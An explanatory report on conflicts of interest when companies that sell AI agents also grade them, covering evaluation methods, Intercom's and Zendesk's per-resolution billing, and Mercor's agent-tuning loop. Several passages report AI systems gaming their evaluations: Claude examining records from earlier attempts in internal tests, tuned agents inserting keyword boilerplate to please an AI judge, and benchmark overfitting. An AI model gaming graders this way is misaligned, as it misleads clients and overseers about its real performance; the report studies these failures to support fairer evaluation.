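# Conflicts of interest when the same company builds AI agents and grades them

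## How sellers of AI agents come to grade them

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as search, email or databases. It runs on the same kind of language model as a chatbot. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) distinguishes the two by noting that a chatbot returns text and waits for the next prompt, while an agent takes a goal from the user and chooses the steps. Businesses buy agents to answer customers, write software and do research. The company selling an agent is often also the one that judges whether it did the work well. That judgment may set the client's bill, help the seller win the next contract or support a claim that a model is safe, so the seller benefits from a generous one.

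A seller in this position has a conflict of interest because it owes other people a fair judgment but has its own stake in the result. The term does not imply dishonesty, and rules about such conflicts do not depend on it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, endorse a standard under which evaluators must step aside if they own shares in the company they are evaluating, whether or not the shares would have swayed them. They also point to forensic science, which had to develop safeguards because expertise and good intentions did not protect examiners from bias. Disclosing a conflict does not remove it. Genasci Smith and colleagues, writing about consumers, observe that disclosure works only for people who have the time and skill to weigh it, and an alternative if they dislike what they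 learn.

### How grading works, and why the seller does it

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the usual procedure. An evaluator gives the agent a task with stated criteria for success and has it attempt the task several times, since it may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Software records a transcript of every message, tool call and intermediate result. The transcript is distinct from the outcome. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

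A grader, which may be a person, a program or an AI model, then scores the transcript, the outcome or both. Fixed checks are code that runs a test or looks up a record. They cost little to run and are repeatable, but they reject good answers in an unexpected form. Human experts can handle such answers, but they are slow and expensive. An AI judge is a language model that scores work against written criteria, called a rubric. It can read thousands of open-ended answers, but its verdicts vary from run to run and need checking against human ones. Many evaluations combine these methods. For a customer who wants a refund, code can confirm that the payment went through and stayed under $100, while an AI judge decides whether the agent explained the decision clearly.

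The seller usually has practical reasons for doing all this itself. The transcripts tend to be stored on its servers, it owns the software that runs the tests, and before release nobody else has the product. It also knows a good deal about what the agent should do. Anthropic advises that the people closest to the product and its users should define success, and it encourages product managers and even salespeople to contribute test tasks. This is sensible engineering advice because salespeople hear what customers complain about, but they also have an interest in selling the product.

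Outsiders are in a weaker position than sellers to grade agents. Kalkar and colleagues, who work for evaluation organisations themselves, argue that developers' control of data, logs and model access lets them largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public sees. Several providers' agreements also restrict benchmarking of their services, according to *IBIB* (2026), a benchmark of business AI systems from the software company Iterate.ai. But the client is better placed than the seller to find out some things, such as whether a refund was right under the client's own policy or whether the customer came back a week later with the same problem. Kalkar and colleagues add that often nobody collects such information.

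### Five points at which a grade can bend

Score inflation is the amount by which a reported score exceeds what a disinterested grader would give. Much of it requires no false marking.

The conflict of interest can begin with the choice of test. If an agent settles 95% of password resets and 40% of disputed charges, it scores 84% on a test with four resets for every dispute, but 51% on a test with four disputes for every reset. Both figures are accurate, so a seller can report the higher one without lying. Anthropic warns of a related fault in one-sided tests, where an agent that searches the web for almost everything will look excellent if every question calls for a search.

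The seller has as much discretion in defining success. A grader may accept an agent's statement that it booked a flight, or may check that the reservation exists. If a vendor charges for each resolved conversation, the definition of "resolved" also affects what the customer pays. The score also depends on how attempts are counted. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row and a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three. Anthropic recommends counting only consistent success for agents that deal with customers, and counting any success where one is enough. That rule is fair if the seller applies it before seeing the results.

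A developer can also mark its own agent leniently, by giving partial credit or the benefit of the doubt, or by giving the AI judge lenient instructions. Anthropic's experience with CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results, shows how much marking can change a score. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. A researcher at the company found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because the answer key read "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so nobody could reproduce them exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive set-up around the model, the score was 95%. Anthropic does not say how much each change contributed. The repairs it describes look justified, and the company also tells developers to read transcripts and make graders hard to cheat. But a developer has a stronger motive to look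 for errors when a score is disappointing than when it is pleasing, so even honest corrections can push scores upward.

A seller can also tune the agent to the grader. Anthropic recommends writing tests first and then improving the agent until it does well on them. This is good engineering, but it makes the final score a poor predictor of performance on new work. The agent may also find shortcuts of its own. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining records from earlier attempts. The standard remedy is a held-out test, which the people and programs tuning the agent never see. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) report that their company, Forum AI, publishes its evaluation standards but keeps its test questions secret so that vendors cannot optimise for them.

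Last, the seller chooses which results to publish. A company that runs ten tests can publish only the best three without misreporting any of them. Leaving results out can also be innocent. Iterate.ai built its benchmark as a test its own releases must pass. In its paper, the company ranks eleven systems from other firms, some of them competitors, and openly leaves out its internal results. This keeps Iterate.ai from awarding itself first place, but it also prevents readers from comparing its product with the others.

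### When inflation pays

A simple model captures the temptation. Let g be what the seller gains from an inflated grade, p the chance that someone exposes the inflation, and L the loss if they do. A seller who cares only about expected profit will inflate when

g > p × L

In a hypothetical case, a client will renew a $100,000 contract only if the agent reaches a certain score, and an honest grade would fall just short. If the seller inflates the grade, it has a 5% chance of being exposed, which would cost it $1 million in refunds and lost customers. The expected loss is therefore $50,000. If the renewal is all profit and the seller keeps it even when exposed, inflating the grade earns $50,000 on average. To eliminate that gain, the chance of exposure would have to rise to 10% or the loss to $2 million.

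The seller has some influence over both quantities on the right-hand side. Exposure is unlikely while only the seller can read the transcripts. And a seller caught choosing a flattering test loses less than one caught faking a grade, because it can defend the choice as a matter of judgment.

The counterargument is that graders have a reputation to protect. A grade is useful only while people believe it, so a grader caught inflating grades loses many other clients too, and a large enough L keeps graders honest without any outside rule. If the seller in the example has a hundred such clients and would lose them all, L is $10 million and the expected loss is $500,000, so no single $100,000 renewal is worth the risk.

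The argument is weaker when inflation is systematic. If one lenient rubric secures all hundred renewals, the gain is also $10 million, and only certain exposure would deter the seller. The argument also assumes that graders know they are inflating. Someone who inflates without noticing does not weigh L, although a large L gives their employer a reason to check. Credit ratings, pollution audits and AI products all offer evidence on whether losses and chances of exposure are high enough in practice to deter inflation.

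### Three safeguards

A client-defined rubric is one that the buyer of the agent writes and controls. The buyer then defines success, and also chooses the test if it supplies the cases. Who writes the rubric can matter a great deal. Goldfarb and colleagues had three AI systems judge the sources cited in answers about the news. One was an AI judge working from experts' criteria, and the other two were coding agents that wrote their own rubrics. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judge with the experts' criteria scored 0.79 in spotting the sources that experts considered bad, while the coding agents scored 0.30 and 0.03. The comparison favoured Forum AI's method from the start, because the company sells expert-based evaluation and the systems were measured against experts applying its own criteria. Still, the size of the gap suggests that letting an AI judge choose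 the criteria is no substitute for stating what one wants.

A buyer can write the grading criteria for an AI agent while the seller runs the grading. Microsoft's *Custom Graders in Copilot Studio* describes a feature that lets organisations turn their own policies into grading criteria on the same platform where they build and manage their agents. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over the computing power, data, funding and model access it needs. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who had authority over the design but not over these resources had partial independence at most. A buyer whose criteria run on the seller's machines is in a similar position.

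A contestable score is one that the affected party can inspect, dispute and have corrected by someone other than its author. It addresses lenient grading, and it raises p because more people look at the marks. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending disputed findings to a panel of evaluators who took no part in the original work, and leaving unresolved points visible in the record. Their procedure gives the right of reply to the company under evaluation, which will mostly object to harsh marks. Catching inflated marks requires giving the buyer or an outsider the same right. Some of the 22 experts at the workshop behind Jackson, Raman and colleagues' *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted a similar arrangement for safety, in which developers would produce the basic risk assessment and outside evaluators could challenge it with their own information.

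Causal measurement estimates what an agent or update changed by comparing cases that had it with a control group of cases, preferably chosen at random, that did not. This addresses tuning to the grader, since an agent that has only learned to score well with an AI judge will show no advantage in customers kept or problems solved. It also narrows the choice of test, because the cases come from live work, though someone must still decide which outcome to count. Anthropic lists such experiments among its methods and notes that they take days or weeks, need many users and cover only changes already in use.

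None of these safeguards stops a seller from withholding a bad result. To prevent this, Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record a plan before testing and issue a public statement after every evaluation. The proposal assumes that the seller cannot stop the evaluator from publishing.

### Degrees of independence

Self-grading is the least independent arrangement, and it is normal practice even for the most serious risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that internal teams typically assess risks and that outsiders can complement their work.

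A seller can instead choose and pay an outsider. Anthropic is to pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), it said at the same time that pooled or government funding would be better. An outsider brings a new perspective but wants to be hired again, which Kalkar and colleagues see as an incentive to be lenient. They compare the arrangement with credit rating, where borrowers pay for the ratings of their own debt. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that assessors who need access to a developer's next model may avoid findings that could lead the developer to withdraw it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, tries to limit these incentives. It says the developer should not own or govern the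 evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on the findings, but it leaves the developer free to choose the evaluator.

Evaluators are most independent of an AI company when someone else chooses and pays them. Kalkar and colleagues propose collecting compulsory fees from AI companies into a common fund, whose administrator would assign the evaluators. Governments can also do the testing. The US standards agency NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, as the trade outlet PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The great majority of safety claims about AI may rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select, but given NIST's programme, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes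 too far in asserting that all of them do.

Outside evaluators can have ties to the seller even if it does not pay them. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objected that the employment check in the AI Evaluator Forum's fuller standard for independent evaluations misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman also objected that an evaluator's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

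## Customer-service agents billed by the resolution at Intercom and Zendesk

In customer service, the client's bill often depends directly on how the seller grades its own agent. Intercom, a San Francisco company that sells businesses software for answering customers' messages, launched an AI agent called Fin in 2023 and charged 99 cents per resolution. A resolution is a conversation that the seller counts as solved by its agent. Intercom's rival Zendesk announced similar pricing in August 2024 (Zendesk, 2024).

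Customer-service software had usually cost a fixed amount for each employee who used it. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Intercom's head of pricing, Aisling O'Reilly, explains that under this model Intercom would lose revenue as Fin improved, because a client with 1,000 support staff might need only 200 if the agent did well. Charging for every conversation was also difficult, because clients in 2023 hesitated to pay for something that might fail. Charging by result moved much of that risk to Intercom, which also took on the job of deciding what counted as a result.

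### Intercom's rules for Fin

*Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a help page by Sher, lists the rules in force in August 2026. To count as a resolution, a conversation must include an actual answer from Fin, not just a greeting. If the customer then replies with something like "that helped", Intercom records a confirmed resolution. If the customer leaves without asking for more help, Intercom records an assumed resolution. Each costs 99 cents. Intercom does not charge if the customer asks a follow-up question or requests a person, and it charges at most once per conversation.

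The period of silence is 24 hours after Fin's last answer, according to a September 2026 version of Fin's pricing page for companies that use another firm's helpdesk software. An Intercom support engineer gave the same figure for Intercom's own platform in 2025. If the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period, Intercom deducts the charge.

If a customer finds Fin's answer useless and leaves annoyed, the client still pays 99 cents. The client pays nothing if Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person. The charge therefore depends partly on how well the seller's agent detects its own failures. Sher advises clients to write rules that make Fin hand customers over sooner.

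Since 12 March 2026, Intercom has also charged for some conversations that a human finishes. It renamed its billing unit an "outcome" and added handoffs that the client has built into a procedure, a multi-step routine the client designs for Fin. Intercom argues that Fin has then done what the client asked, for example by collecting the details of a disputed payment before passing it on. That is a fair argument where the preparation saves staff time. But the same handoff is free if the client puts the instruction in its general escalation settings, so a client needs to know which menu it is using. For sales conversations, Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin finds that a prospect meets the client's criteria and 99 cents when it turns one away.

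These rules give Intercom a reason to prefer an agent that guesses. Intercom earns 99 cents if the customer disappears after Fin offers an answer, but nothing if the customer disappears after Fin asks a clarifying question. There is no evidence that Intercom has tuned Fin this way, and an agent that guessed badly would lose clients. Sher writes on the same page that Intercom never charges when a customer explicitly asks for a human, but also describes an exception. Intercom does charge if the client has switched on a setting that collects information before the handover and the customer then goes quiet.

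Intercom's marketing describes a stricter test than the company applies. Fin's *Per-Resolution vs Per-Conversation AI Pricing* says Fin counts only cases in which the customer's issue "was confirmed solved", and Stripe's article gives a similar account. But Intercom's notice about the March 2026 change says assumed resolutions remain billable.

Much larger sums than 99 cents can also depend on the count. On Fin's guarantee page, Intercom offers $1 million to clients in a special programme if their resolution rate does not reach 65%. The programme is for clients with more than 250,000 conversations a month. At that volume, a month at 64.9% would fall 250 resolutions short, so whether Intercom owed the money could depend on how 250 silent customers were classified.

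### The dispute over staff who step in

In January 2025, a client posted *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (bosbeest, 2025) on Intercom's forum, objecting to paying for answers that the client's own staff had corrected. The client's company supplies photo equipment to theme parks and museums, where visitors have to queue when a machine breaks. When Fin sent a customer a list of useless steps, staff would interrupt with the right answer. Intercom still counted a resolution by Fin because the customer had not yet asked for a person. During a server failure, staff wrote to every affected customer and, by bosbeest's account, paid about a dollar for each reply. To avoid the charge, they would have had to let customers try the wrong steps until they asked for help.

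According to bosbeest, Intercom's reason was that a dishonest client could avoid ever paying by interrupting every good answer before the customer had time to confirm it. The client therefore has a conflict of interest too, since it gains when a success goes unrecorded.

Intercom's worry is reasonable, because a client could have staff post one meaningless line after each of Fin's answers. But a client whose staff really solve the problem has little to gain, since it saves 99 cents on an interaction that costs $6 on average when handled by a human, according to Intercom's own marketing. Clients save money only if the staff replies are token ones, and Intercom could look for those. One forum member suggested excluding conversations in which a person had written more than a certain amount. Another, Peter Moriarty, suggested measuring how often each client's staff override Fin and investigating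 unusually high rates. Either approach would catch some cheating without charging every client when its staff correct Fin.

Intercom's support engineers at first recommended better documentation, or switching Fin off during outages. One later agreed that stepping in showed good judgment and passed the complaint on. At a product event on 21 May 2025, Intercom announced that it would no longer charge when a member of staff replied after Fin, but it withdrew the announcement within two weeks. In a second thread, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025), Intercom called the announcement a "misstep" in describing how billing worked. The client answered that the promise had appeared on a huge slide beside the chief product officer.

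As of August 2026, Intercom still charges when a member of staff takes over or closes a conversation after Fin has answered, unless the customer has asked for more help. But it seems to have relaxed one part of the rule. In April 2025, Intercom charged even if the customer had asked a follow-up question and a member of staff answered it before Fin could. The current page omits that case and treats a follow-up question as a request for more help.

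In four weeks, bosbeest found 40 conversations involving Fin, 16 of which Intercom had marked as resolved. The client judged that nine of the 16 were not solved. By that count, Fin resolved seven conversations, or 17.5%, rather than the reported 40%. (The post gives 12.5%, apparently a slip.) The sample is tiny, and the client had an obvious grievance.

Another client reported much better results in evidueMaker's (2026) thread, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*. That client had about 2,000 conversations a month, and its audits typically found only a handful of false resolutions. In most of them, Fin had given a good answer that the customer ignored or disliked. This client judged the quality of the answer, while bosbeest asked whether the problem had gone away, so their results may differ partly because they defined false resolutions differently. Fin also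 probably does better on questions that a help article can answer than on problems with faulty equipment.

### Zendesk's check before billing

Zendesk requires more than a customer's silence before it bills for a resolution. Since 18 May 2026, it has sorted the work of its AI agents into three tiers. An assisted escalation is a conversation in which the agent helped, perhaps by checking the customer's identity, before a person finished the job. If the agent handled the request alone and 72 hours pass without a follow-up, a language model reads the conversation. If the model judges that the request was satisfactorily resolved, the conversation becomes a verified resolution. Otherwise, it becomes a contained resolution. The client pays only for verified resolutions.

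This check should catch some of the cases that Intercom bills. If a customer writes "this is useless" and then stays silent for 72 hours, a competent reader can see that the answer failed. A Zendesk client's experience under an older rule shows why the check is useful. Zendesk's automatic email replies suggested help articles. If the customer opened one and nobody replied publicly within 72 hours, Zendesk could count a resolution without having a model check the result.

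The client commented on the launch notice, *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions* (James, 2024), reporting that about 30% of roughly 100 real tickets in a test had not been solved automatically. Some customers had written on a Thursday, found the article unhelpful and waited until Monday for an overworked employee, but the software had already recorded a success by then. Zendesk replied that it would study adding a language-model check to these emails.

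The model that checks resolutions reads only the text of the conversation, so it may accept a promise that a refund is on its way when no money has moved. It also has no record of a phone call the customer makes the next day. Zendesk designs the model and earns money when the model approves a conversation. TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software* reports that Zendesk describes the verification as independent, but a separate model under the same owner is independent only in a technical sense. AI judges can also have biases, including a preference for the output of related models. Zendesk's description of the tiers gives no error rate for the check.

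Zendesk also applies a looser standard to its headline figure than to its invoices. Before the May 2026 change, its automated resolution rate counted only verified resolutions. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the rate now includes contained ones as well. If 400 of an agent's 1,000 conversations end as verified resolutions and 200 as contained ones, the old formula gives 40% and the new one 60%. Zendesk warned clients that their rates might rise, and it shows the two categories separately. But a manager who sees only the headline rate may renew a contract partly because of conversations that failed Zendesk's own check.

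Zendesk's advanced product used to let clients define "custom resolutions" for their reports, for instance by marking a certain step in a conversation as a success. Zendesk (2025) announced that it would remove the feature on 28 February 2026, saying that its own measure better showed whether customers had got help. That may well be true, since reaching a step in a script is weak evidence that a customer was helped. But clients lost a count that they controlled and could compare with Zendesk's.

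### Agreeing on success by contract

Sierra, which also sells customer-service agents, negotiates the definition of a billable outcome with each client. The outcome may be a solved problem, a sale or a customer persuaded not to cancel. In *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, Sierra promises to agree on the criteria for every outcome beforehand and says it usually charges nothing when a person has to take over. According to its listing on the marketplace run by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, a private offer to each client sets both the definition and how outcomes are counted.

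This comes closer to a client-defined rubric than anything in Intercom's or Zendesk's standard terms, although the seller still has to agree. The two sides can also choose outcomes the client can check in its own records, such as a sale. Because the offers are private, outsiders cannot tell whether Sierra or the client does the counting, or what happens when they disagree.

Decagon, another competitor, lets clients avoid the argument by paying a lower price for each conversation, whatever its result, instead of paying for each resolution. Jiang, its product director, reports in *Pricing the AI Agent Economy* (2024) that most clients choose to pay by the conversation. Jiang argues that no client wants to spend time disputing cases in which an upset customer leaves and the seller counts that as a success.

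When a company charges by the conversation, clients also pay for conversations that its agent fails to resolve. In Intercom's worked example, an agent handles 50,000 conversations a month and resolves 65% of them. The bill is $32,175 at 99 cents per resolution and $40,000 at 80 cents per conversation. At those prices, paying by the conversation is cheaper only if the agent resolves more than about 81%. Intercom chose the prices, and the comparison assumes that its count of resolutions is correct. Under Decagon's model, the bill doesn't depend on how many conversations are counted as resolved. But Decagon still reports a resolution rate, which it defines as the share of conversations that its agent handles without passing them to a person, and a high rate helps it keep the client.

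### Auditing a month's bill

A client can test the seller's count by checking a sample of conversations. Suppose a monthly bill covers 600 resolutions at 99 cents each, or $594 in all. Customers confirmed 250 resolutions, and the seller assumed the other 350 problems were solved. The client picks 100 of those 350 at random, reads the transcripts and looks for later emails or calls from the same customers. It finds that in 20 of the 100 cases, the customer still had the problem.

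The best estimate is that 20% of all the assumed resolutions, or 70, are wrong. Another sample would give a somewhat different figure. For a share s found in a random sample of n conversations, the usual 95% interval is approximately

s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

Here that is 20% plus or minus 7.8 percentage points, or between 43 and 97 of the 350 conversations. (Because the client has read more than a quarter of the 350, a finer calculation narrows the range to between 47 and 93.) If all the confirmed resolutions are sound, the client has received about 530 real ones for $594, which is about $1.12 each (between $1.07 and $1.18) instead of 99 cents.

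Clients should search for later contacts because Intercom deducts a charge only when the customer returns to the same conversation. Someone who gives up on Fin and sends an email three days later starts a new conversation, so the charge stands. A contributor to evidueMaker's thread recommends matching customers' email addresses and phone numbers across all channels, first within 72 hours and then within seven days. The client must then read a sample of the matches, because some customers will have returned about something else. If the agent issues refunds or changes subscriptions, the client should also check that the payment system recorded the action.

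About $69 is at stake in this example. At three minutes per conversation, the audit takes five hours, which would probably cost more than the client could recover. But the precision of the estimate depends mainly on the sample size, not the size of the bill. A client with 60,000 resolutions in the same proportions could also read just 100 transcripts and challenge about $6,900. A small client could instead draw one sample from a year of bills, where the same error rate would amount to about $830.

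The auditor has a conflict of interest too, since each failure it finds is a reason to pay the seller less. The client should therefore define "solved" in writing before it draws the sample. It can also mix in conversations that the seller did not bill and have someone review them all without knowing which were billed. Even a perfect audit can't show how many customers would have solved their problem without the agent, because measuring that requires a control group.

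### Making the count contestable

Clients need to see what they are paying for before they can dispute a charge, and both companies do fairly well at showing them. Intercom lets clients find every charged conversation through its performance reports, though a contributor to bosbeest's first thread who had built an auditing tool complained that the invoices don't list them. In May 2026, Zendesk (2026) introduced an itemised table of billed resolutions and said it would keep the data for up to two years, although some entries have no ticket attached. Under its new pricing, Zendesk also shows why it assigned a conversation to a tier. Since August 2026, according to Zendesk's *Announcing new export and filtering options for the Resolution dashboards* (2026), clients have been able to export their usage for any dates they choose, which makes it easier to draw a random sample.

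Even with access, a client can dispute a charge only if it breaks the company's own definition of a resolution. Most of the 70 failures in the invented audit would not be billing errors under Intercom's rule, because it counts an answer followed by silence as a resolution. The client could show that the rule is a poor measure of success, but not that Intercom had misapplied it. Zendesk's clients have a better case in principle, because its standard is that the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. Charging for an unsolved problem is therefore a mistake by the company's own definition. But this standard is vaguer than Intercom's, since two honest readers can disagree about what is satisfactory, while anyone can verify that a customer did not reply.

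The ways to get a refund are more limited. Intercom's deduction for returning customers is automatic and has no stated time limit, but it applies only if the customer returns in the same conversation. A client that disagrees with a Zendesk tier can only contact Zendesk Customer Support. In its instructions, Zendesk sets no deadline for a decision and does not promise a credit if the client is right. New Intercom clients have one remedy that does not depend on grading. Under Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025), they can reclaim what they spent on Fin within 90 days without giving a reason, provided they have used it in at least 250 paid conversations. After that, an unhappy client can only dispute individual charges or leave.

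The weakest point is that both companies make the first ruling on disputed charges, which they would have to refund if the client won. Intercom's *Terms of Service* (2025) send unresolved disputes to arbitration, so an outsider could eventually hear a case. But few clients would go to arbitration over $69, and an arbitrator would presumably apply the silence rule as written. The same terms forbid clients to publish information about the service's performance, which makes it harder for them to learn from each other's findings. Taken literally, the ban would cover the audit above, but in practice Intercom answered bosbeest's figures on its own forum and left them there.

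A better arrangement would have an outsider acceptable to both sides check a random sample of billed conversations each quarter against a definition in the contract. The seller would then have, say, 30 days to refund the estimated share of errors across the entire bill. Before each audit, both sides would state the error rate they expected, and the one further from the result would pay for the audit. A client that called good answers bad would risk having to pay, as would a seller that insisted every silent customer was satisfied. Large clients could probably negotiate such a clause with a company like Sierra, but a small business on Intercom's standard terms has little bargaining power.

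## Mercor's agents and the tests they are tuned to pass

Intercom and Zendesk grade their agents to calculate customers' bills, while Mercor uses grades to build agents. The company became known for recruiting experts to train and test models for AI developers, and in March 2026 it launched a platform for creating and improving other businesses' agents. Its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that investors had valued the company at $20 billion. The investors included Salesforce, which sells its own agents.

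Mercor often helps write the tests for a client's agent, tunes the agent until it does well on them, and then reports the score. A high score makes the client's money seem well spent, so Mercor benefits from a high score even if no fee depends on it.

### How Mercor scores an agent

Lei (2026) describes the parts of the system in *Agent Eval Systems*. A task is an instruction, such as writing a brief about a large customer before an executive meeting. The test environment is a mock-up of the client's systems, with invented customer records and support tickets. Mercor's graders, called verifiers, are scripts or AI agents that return a score from 0 to 1 with an explanation. One verifier might check that a file is in the right folder, and another might compare a slide deck with a model answer.

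The overall score is a weighted average. If s is a verifier's score and w its weight, the total is

(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

In live use, each verifier has a condition that decides whether it runs, and verifiers that don't run are left out of both sums. This is sensible because a slide-deck check shouldn't count on a task without slides, but it gives the condition as much influence on the total as a weight. For example, if three equally weighted verifiers would return 1, 1 and 0.4, the total is 0.8 when all three run and 1 when the third doesn't.

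Weights can also determine which version of an agent is kept. Suppose version A scores 0.90 for accuracy and 0.60 for formatting, while version B scores 0.70 and 0.95.

| Weight on accuracy | Weight on formatting | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | **0.810** | 0.775 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.750 | **0.825** |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.690 | **0.875** |

Swapping the two weights reverses the result. Version A wins only if accuracy carries more than about 64% of the weight, so even equal weights, which look neutral, favour the less accurate agent. Mercor can also set a threshold by making a verifier "blocking", which means that the agent must revise its work until it reaches a minimum score. A minimum of 0.8 for accuracy would hold back a typical brief from version B, however good it looked.

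An average can also hide losses on particular tasks. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) examines sixteen automatically tuned agents. After tuning, every agent could do some tasks it had failed before, but could no longer do some it had previously managed.

### The fixer agent

Mercor's tuning loop starts with a copy of the client's current agent, which attempts every test. A second AI agent, the fixer, reads the first one's files, transcripts, scores and explanations. It diagnoses the failures and edits the prompts and other instructions around the model. The edited version takes the tests again. It becomes the leading candidate if its overall score on a validation set (the cases used to choose between versions) rises and its cost and speed remain acceptable. Otherwise the system keeps the earlier version and tries again.

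The fixer reads the explanations, so it learns what each grader rewards. Hiding the explanations would be a poor remedy, though. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop on an agent that writes reports with citations. Tuning with separate comments on each aspect of the citations raised the score on new tasks by 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1, while tuning with only a single number as feedback lowered it by 0.021. They ran each version only twice, but it makes sense that an agent improves more when the feedback explains what went wrong.

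### Why the score can rise without the quality

Lei concedes that "verifiers can be gamed" and that an agent will learn any shortcut a verifier rewards. Mercor advises using fixed checks where possible and comparing the other verifiers with human judgment.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example from contract and compliance review. An AI judge scored an agent's explanations of the faults it found, and the judge favoured certain keywords. The optimising model rewrote the agent's instructions so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of those keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding faults.

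Shortcuts like this can account for most of a large gain. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) audited the largest gains from automatic tuning on twelve benchmarks. Adding one sentence to the original agent's instructions typically reproduced 90% of the gain, often because the grader accepted only one answer format and the sentence specified it. After they repaired the graders, the median gain fell from 17.6 percentage points to 0.8. They chose the largest gains, where shortcuts were most likely, so these figures don't describe tuning in general.

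In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) covered a more varied set. In 21 cases where tuning clearly raised the score, they attributed an average of 54% of the gain to overfitting, meaning tricks that work only on that benchmark, and 14% to extra computing. In one case, the agent had to do chores in a simulated household. Tuning turned it into a 503-line program that scored 100% without using its language model. Coding tasks showed much less overfitting.

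Luck can inflate a score even when the grader has no loophole. Suppose ten versions of an agent all have a true score of 0.70, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the ten will score about 0.78 on average, and the loop keeps that version. In a study by Lumer and colleagues, the chosen version gained 0.202 on the 24 validation tasks but 0.079 on 500 tasks about new topics, so the validation result overstated the improvement about 2.6 times. Nearly half of that version's instructions were memorised answers to training questions, but these didn't raise its score even on the same questions, so Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to selection from a small, noisy set. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), the final version's test score fell below the best validation score in 115 of 162 runs, although harder test tasks may explain part of that.

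Tuning still helped in Lumer and colleagues' experiment, but a client who saw only the validation score would have expected far more than it got.

### A test the seller cannot see

In Lei's account, Mercor uses the validation set to pick the winning version, and there is no held-out test that Mercor cannot access. A client could add one by setting aside a random sample of real cases before the project begins and keeping them off Mercor's platform. It would later run the old and new agents on those cases and tell Mercor only the two overall scores. If the client also shared the failed cases, the fixer could tune the agent to them, and the client would need fresh cases. Even when only the scores are shared, the client should use the test sparingly, because *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) notes that repeated selection on a fixed held-out set overfits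 that set as well.

An agent has to read the test cases to attempt them, so the test isn't secret if the agent runs on the seller's servers. In *Enterprise AI meets human intelligence*, Mercor offers to deploy agents on infrastructure the client controls, which would solve this. Lei warns that if Mercor sees little of the client's live work, it can improve the agent less. But the client only has to withhold a sample for a held-out test, and it can release those cases for tuning once it has finished testing with them.

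Testing an agent on new cases is not enough if the old grader still marks the answers. The boilerplate in Wahi's example would have scored well with that grader on any contract. So the client's own staff should mark at least some of the answers, without knowing which version of the agent wrote them.

Small clients may not have enough cases for a precise test. By the formula used earlier for auditing a bill, if an agent passes 80% of 20 cases, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, compared with 4 points for 400 cases. Most of Wahi's held-out sets contained four to eight cases, so a single case could move the result by 12 to 25 points. Wahi dropped held-out tests for collections of fewer than 20 cases.

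A client can also read the fixer's edits. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tuned prompts against deliberately flawed graders. True quality generally fell, but the prompts often described in plain language the shortcut that exploited the flaw, and deleting those passages recovered some of the quality. However, they told the model that deleted the passages which shortcut to look for, and a client would have to spot it unaided. Reading the edits can't replace a held-out test. In two of Ding and colleagues' coding cases, an inspection found no overfitting, yet the tuned agent did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

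### Who controls the rubric

A held-out test measures whether an agent meets a standard, but someone must still choose the standard. Calling a rubric "client-defined" can obscure who drafts the criteria, who sets the weights and thresholds, who can change them and who holds the test cases, since the client may control only one of these.

Mercor and its clients share the work of writing the tests. In *Introducing Mercor Enterprise AI* (Hiremath, 2026), the company promises to generate success criteria from the way a client's best performers work. *Why AI Agents Get Stuck in POC* (Gonzalez, Lei and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a client's employees write the tests for internal processes, and that outside practitioners, whom Mercor supplies, write those for agents that deal with customers. Salesforce gives its clients more control. According to its *Create Custom Scorers for Agent Testing*,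 the client writes the prompt that tells a language model how to judge a conversation, or has its own reviewers enter the scores.

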